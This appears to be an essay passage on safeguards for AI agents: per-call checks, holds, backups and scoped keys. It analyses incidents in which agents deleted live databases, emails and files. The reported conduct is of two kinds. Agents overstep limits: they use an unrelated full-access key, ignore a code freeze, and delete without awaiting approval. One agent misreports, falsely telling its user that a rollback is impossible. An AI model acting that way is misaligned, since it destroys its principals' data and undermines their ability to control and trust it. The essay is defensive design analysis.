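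The harm score can also miss unsafe actions by agents. It is trained on pairs of replies in which people mark the safer one and label each as safe or unsafe (*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024). A person who sees only the text of a delete command may not know what it would delete, so the label may be wrong.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) assigns a cost to each token. The discounted total must stay within the budget in every reply, as in the stricter version of the walker's budget. The method enforces this by adding a record of the safety budget to the state while the model writes. The protection depends on how well the costs measure harm. The discount also applies at each token, so with γ = 0.99, a deletion with a cost of 1 on the hundredth token would add only 0.37 to the total and would stay within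 a budget of 0.5.

*ToolSafe* (2026) uses a model to check each tool call before the harness executes it. The model receives the user's request, the history of the run, the proposed call and, if available, a description of the tool, then labels the call safe or unsafe.

Other researchers judge the whole run. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that a run can be unsafe even if each call looks harmless. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) describes a general shift from testing single responses to testing whole runs. *TRACE* (2026) classifies complete transcripts because a step halfway through can be dangerous even when the final reply looks harmless.

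*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) measures both. It reports the share of runs in which the agent calls a tool from a list of unsafe ones, and the share that a language model judges unsafe after reading the full record. An agent that deletes 300 emails with a mail tool that isn't on the list could score perfectly on the first measure and fail the second. The first measure also counts a run only once, whether the agent makes one unsafe call or 300.

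A check before each call can stop an agent from deleting a database, whereas a verdict on the finished run comes too late. But the check may lack the information it needs, because requests to delete an abandoned test volume and a live one can differ only in an identification number. *Specification-based Security Evaluation* includes the state of the environment in its record of a run. In the next case, a check would have needed more than the text of the command.

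### One request to a cloud provider

The request in the table came from an agent at PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for reservations and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder and the cloud provider, Railway, published separate accounts that match on the main steps.

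The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in a test copy of the system when it found a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which required an access key, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in the account. The agent then sent a single `volumeDelete` request, which deleted the live database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

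Searching for a key destroys nothing, but finding it gave the agent a command that could delete the live database, which it probably didn't have before. In Hans and colleagues' terms, the search took the agent from a safe state to a critical one, and the delete request was the fatal action.

According to Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), nobody could cancel the request because it was sent directly to Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted volumes at once. A user who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway already knew about the difference. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the API deletes immediately and permanently.

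Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Railway then recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Good Morning America, 2026). Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from reaching someone who could act.

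Whether the deletion could be reversed depended on who was trying. PocketOS could not reverse it because the backups it knew about were on the deleted volume, but Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere and could restore the data. Some of the harm was permanent either way, since people arrived to collect rental cars on the Saturday and the rental firms had no record of them.

### A deletion that only seemed final

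In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies and was testing the agent. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent was still able to make them.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run unauthorized commands after some database queries came back empty, and that it had destroyed months of work in seconds. This account is weak evidence for the cause and the timing. The agent also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier point, was impossible, but he later wrote in a post, reproduced by LatestLY (2025), that the rollback did work.

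Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent meant for development had deleted production data, the data in live use. The deletion was possible because the agent had access to that data before it issued any commands. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* dates Masad's statement to 20 July and adds that the company had backups.

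Lemkin's deletion was reversible, but the loss could have become permanent if he had believed the agent's wrong answer until the backups expired. An undo helps only if the user knows it exists. A rollback can also discard more good work the later it happens. Replit, quoted in The Stack (2025), says that a rollback affects the entire development environment, including people's own edits. Someone who notices the damage a week late may therefore have to give up a week of good work.

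### A fast series

Both databases disappeared within seconds, but in February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, watched a deletion as it was happening. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but then deleted more than 200 emails from her main one.

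An earlier summary may have made this possible. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue suspected that the main inbox was too large for the agent. When a model's input becomes too long, the agent compresses earlier text to make room, and that text included her instruction to wait. If the summary left the instruction out, the agent could still act on the inbox without that limit.

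In a 23 February post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026), Yue wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) also says that her remote attempts failed. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete the emails. Whether a deletion like this is reversible depends on whether the mail program moves messages to a trash folder or removes them for good.

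Her response delay included the run to the computer, because a stop command that has no effect doesn't end the delay. Suppose an agent deletes five emails per second and the first effective correction comes after 60 seconds. The loss is

5 × 60 = 300 emails

although each deletion is minor. The table compares this with other ways to delete an inbox of 1,000 emails. All of its figures are illustrative.

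| Response delay | One command for the whole inbox | Five deletions per second | One deletion every ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1,000 lost | 50 lost | 1 lost |
| 60 seconds | 1,000 lost | 300 lost | 6 lost |
| 200 seconds | 1,000 lost | 1,000 lost | 20 lost |

A faster response saves most of the inbox when the agent deletes emails in a series, but it can't help when a single command deletes them all. If the owner can tolerate losing 100 emails, the delay tolerance for the fast series is 20 seconds, too short for someone away from the computer. A simple program on the mail server could block the agent after 20 deletions in a minute, which would limit the loss to 20 emails however long the owner took to arrive.

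Deleting one email is normal, so a check on single commands would probably miss the series. The server has to count the deletions, just as the walker had to keep track of its remaining budget.

A larger accident shows how the two patterns can overlap. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* gives the more exact time but says "allegedly". SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the mishandling of junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. If a program follows these links while deleting a folder, it also deletes files stored elsewhere.

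At an even pace, that is about 466 files per second. A user who stopped the process after 60 seconds would have lost 28,000 files and saved 20,000. One command can start such a deletion, so the agent may take a single action while the disk carries out a long series of them. How much the user loses depends on whether anything can interrupt the command once it has started.

### Why deciding more often does not help

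A `volumeDelete` request is an impulse action, so it removes the whole volume whether the agent decides every ten seconds or ten times a second. If the agent instead deletes one item per step, the number of items lost is the response delay divided by the step size δ. With a 60-second delay, cutting δ from 0.2 to 0.02 seconds raises the loss from 300 items to 3,000.

Retraining doesn't help in time either, because its latency is far longer than nine seconds.

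A designer can change how much one command does. Crane complained that Railway's API had no rate limit or waiting period for destructive requests. If an agent could delete only single records, at five per second, erasing a database of a million records would take about 56 hours. The owner would start losing records in the first second but would have time to save most of them. The limit would slow legitimate large deletions just as much, so providers are more likely to allow the large command and delay its effect.

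### A hold that outlasts the response

A hold puts time between a command and its permanent effect. During that time, someone can cancel the command. The hold prevents the loss only if

length of the hold > time to notice + time to decide + time for the cancellation to take effect

The right side is the response delay, so the hold sets the delay tolerance. An immediate deletion has a delay tolerance of zero. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended its 48-hour hold to deletions made through the API. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so this hold would have given him almost two days to cancel the deletion.

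It might not protect a company whose agents work unattended. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on a Friday and nobody looks until 9:00 on Monday, the response delay is at least 64 hours and the data is gone. A notification helps people notice sooner. Railway now emails administrators a restoration link when someone deletes a volume, according to a staff reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*.

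Finding the source of a problem can take even longer. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Some providers keep deleted data for longer. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder that keeps items for 30 days, but users can also empty it immediately. An agent with that permission can still delete data permanently, using two commands instead of one. The delay also has to apply to every way of deleting the data. Railway's dashboard had a delay in April, but the agent's request bypassed it by going through the API.

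An instruction to wait does not prevent an agent from acting. Yue told her agent to wait for her approval, Lemkin declared a freeze, and Crane's agent had a rule against destructive commands, but each agent was still technically able to continue. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* draws the same conclusion about PocketOS, that rules in a prompt are not enforceable controls. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. This would work like the overseer's approval in MONA, except that it would block the action instead of shaping what the agent learns. The confirmation offers little protection if the owner approves every request without reading it.

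### Copies and narrower keys

A backup limits the loss from a deletion to whatever changed since the last copy. According to its documentation, Railway offers daily backups that it keeps for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. With daily copies, an owner who notices the deletion at once loses at most 24 hours of data. If an agent deletes some records and nobody notices for ten days, all the remaining daily copies lack those records too. The owner then needs a weekly copy, which can be missing up to a week of work from before the deletion. The provider must therefore also keep backups for longer than the response delay.

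The copy must also be out of reach of the command that destroys the original. Crane's backups were on the same volume as the database, so one request removed both. Even separate backups may be incomplete. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that the backups saved only part of the data.

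Narrower permissions remove the fatal action. The PocketOS agent's request would have failed with a key that could only manage web addresses, even if the model was wrong about the volume. Crane wrote that every Railway key has full access, but Abdelwahab of Railway replied that the company also offers keys for a single workspace or project, and conceded that its website did not make the choice obvious. If the test copy and the live database belonged to the same project, a project key might not have been enough, because the agent would have needed a key for the test environment alone.

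The *Isolation* survey argues that safe tool use depends less on the model inferring the right behaviour than on interfaces that state clearly what each tool may do. This seems right for single commands, since an agent can't run a command it lacks permission for, even when the model is wrong. Abdelwahab goes further and claims that an agent can't "go rogue" if Railway gives it only a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, because the survey warns that permitted calls can add up to an unsafe run. For example, an agent allowed to delete one email at a time can still empty an inbox.

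Designers also need to test these protections where a failure would do no harm. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a test that destroyed the kind of data the safeguards were meant to protect.

### What the waiting costs

Suppose an agent needs 500 commands for a task and each takes ten seconds, so that it finishes in 83 minutes. With a ten-minute hold on every command, the task would take more than 84 hours. If only two of the commands delete anything, and the hold applies only to those, it adds 20 minutes. A hold is therefore practical when the designer knows which commands are destructive, but it does not protect against any that the designer has overlooked.

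*Soft deletion* avoids most of this delay. The provider takes the data offline immediately but keeps it for a while, so the agent can carry on as if the data were gone. The main cost is storage. Akamai's *Delete a volume* describes an irreversible deletion that ends the charges for the volume. A provider that kept the data for another 48 hours would have to absorb the storage cost or charge customers for it.

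Soft deletion also leaves the service down, because the owner of a volume in Railway's 48-hour window can't use the files until someone restores it. Soft deletion is good enough if a violation means permanent loss of data. But if customers at a rental counter being unable to get their cars counts as a violation, it happens as soon as the volume goes offline, and only a delay before then would prevent it. Railway also offers this kind of delay, by holding changes for review until the user deploys them.

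The preference is reversed for a file of passwords that someone has published by mistake. Every minute of waiting exposes the passwords to more people, so the agent should be able to take the file offline at once, and the provider should delay only its permanent erasure.
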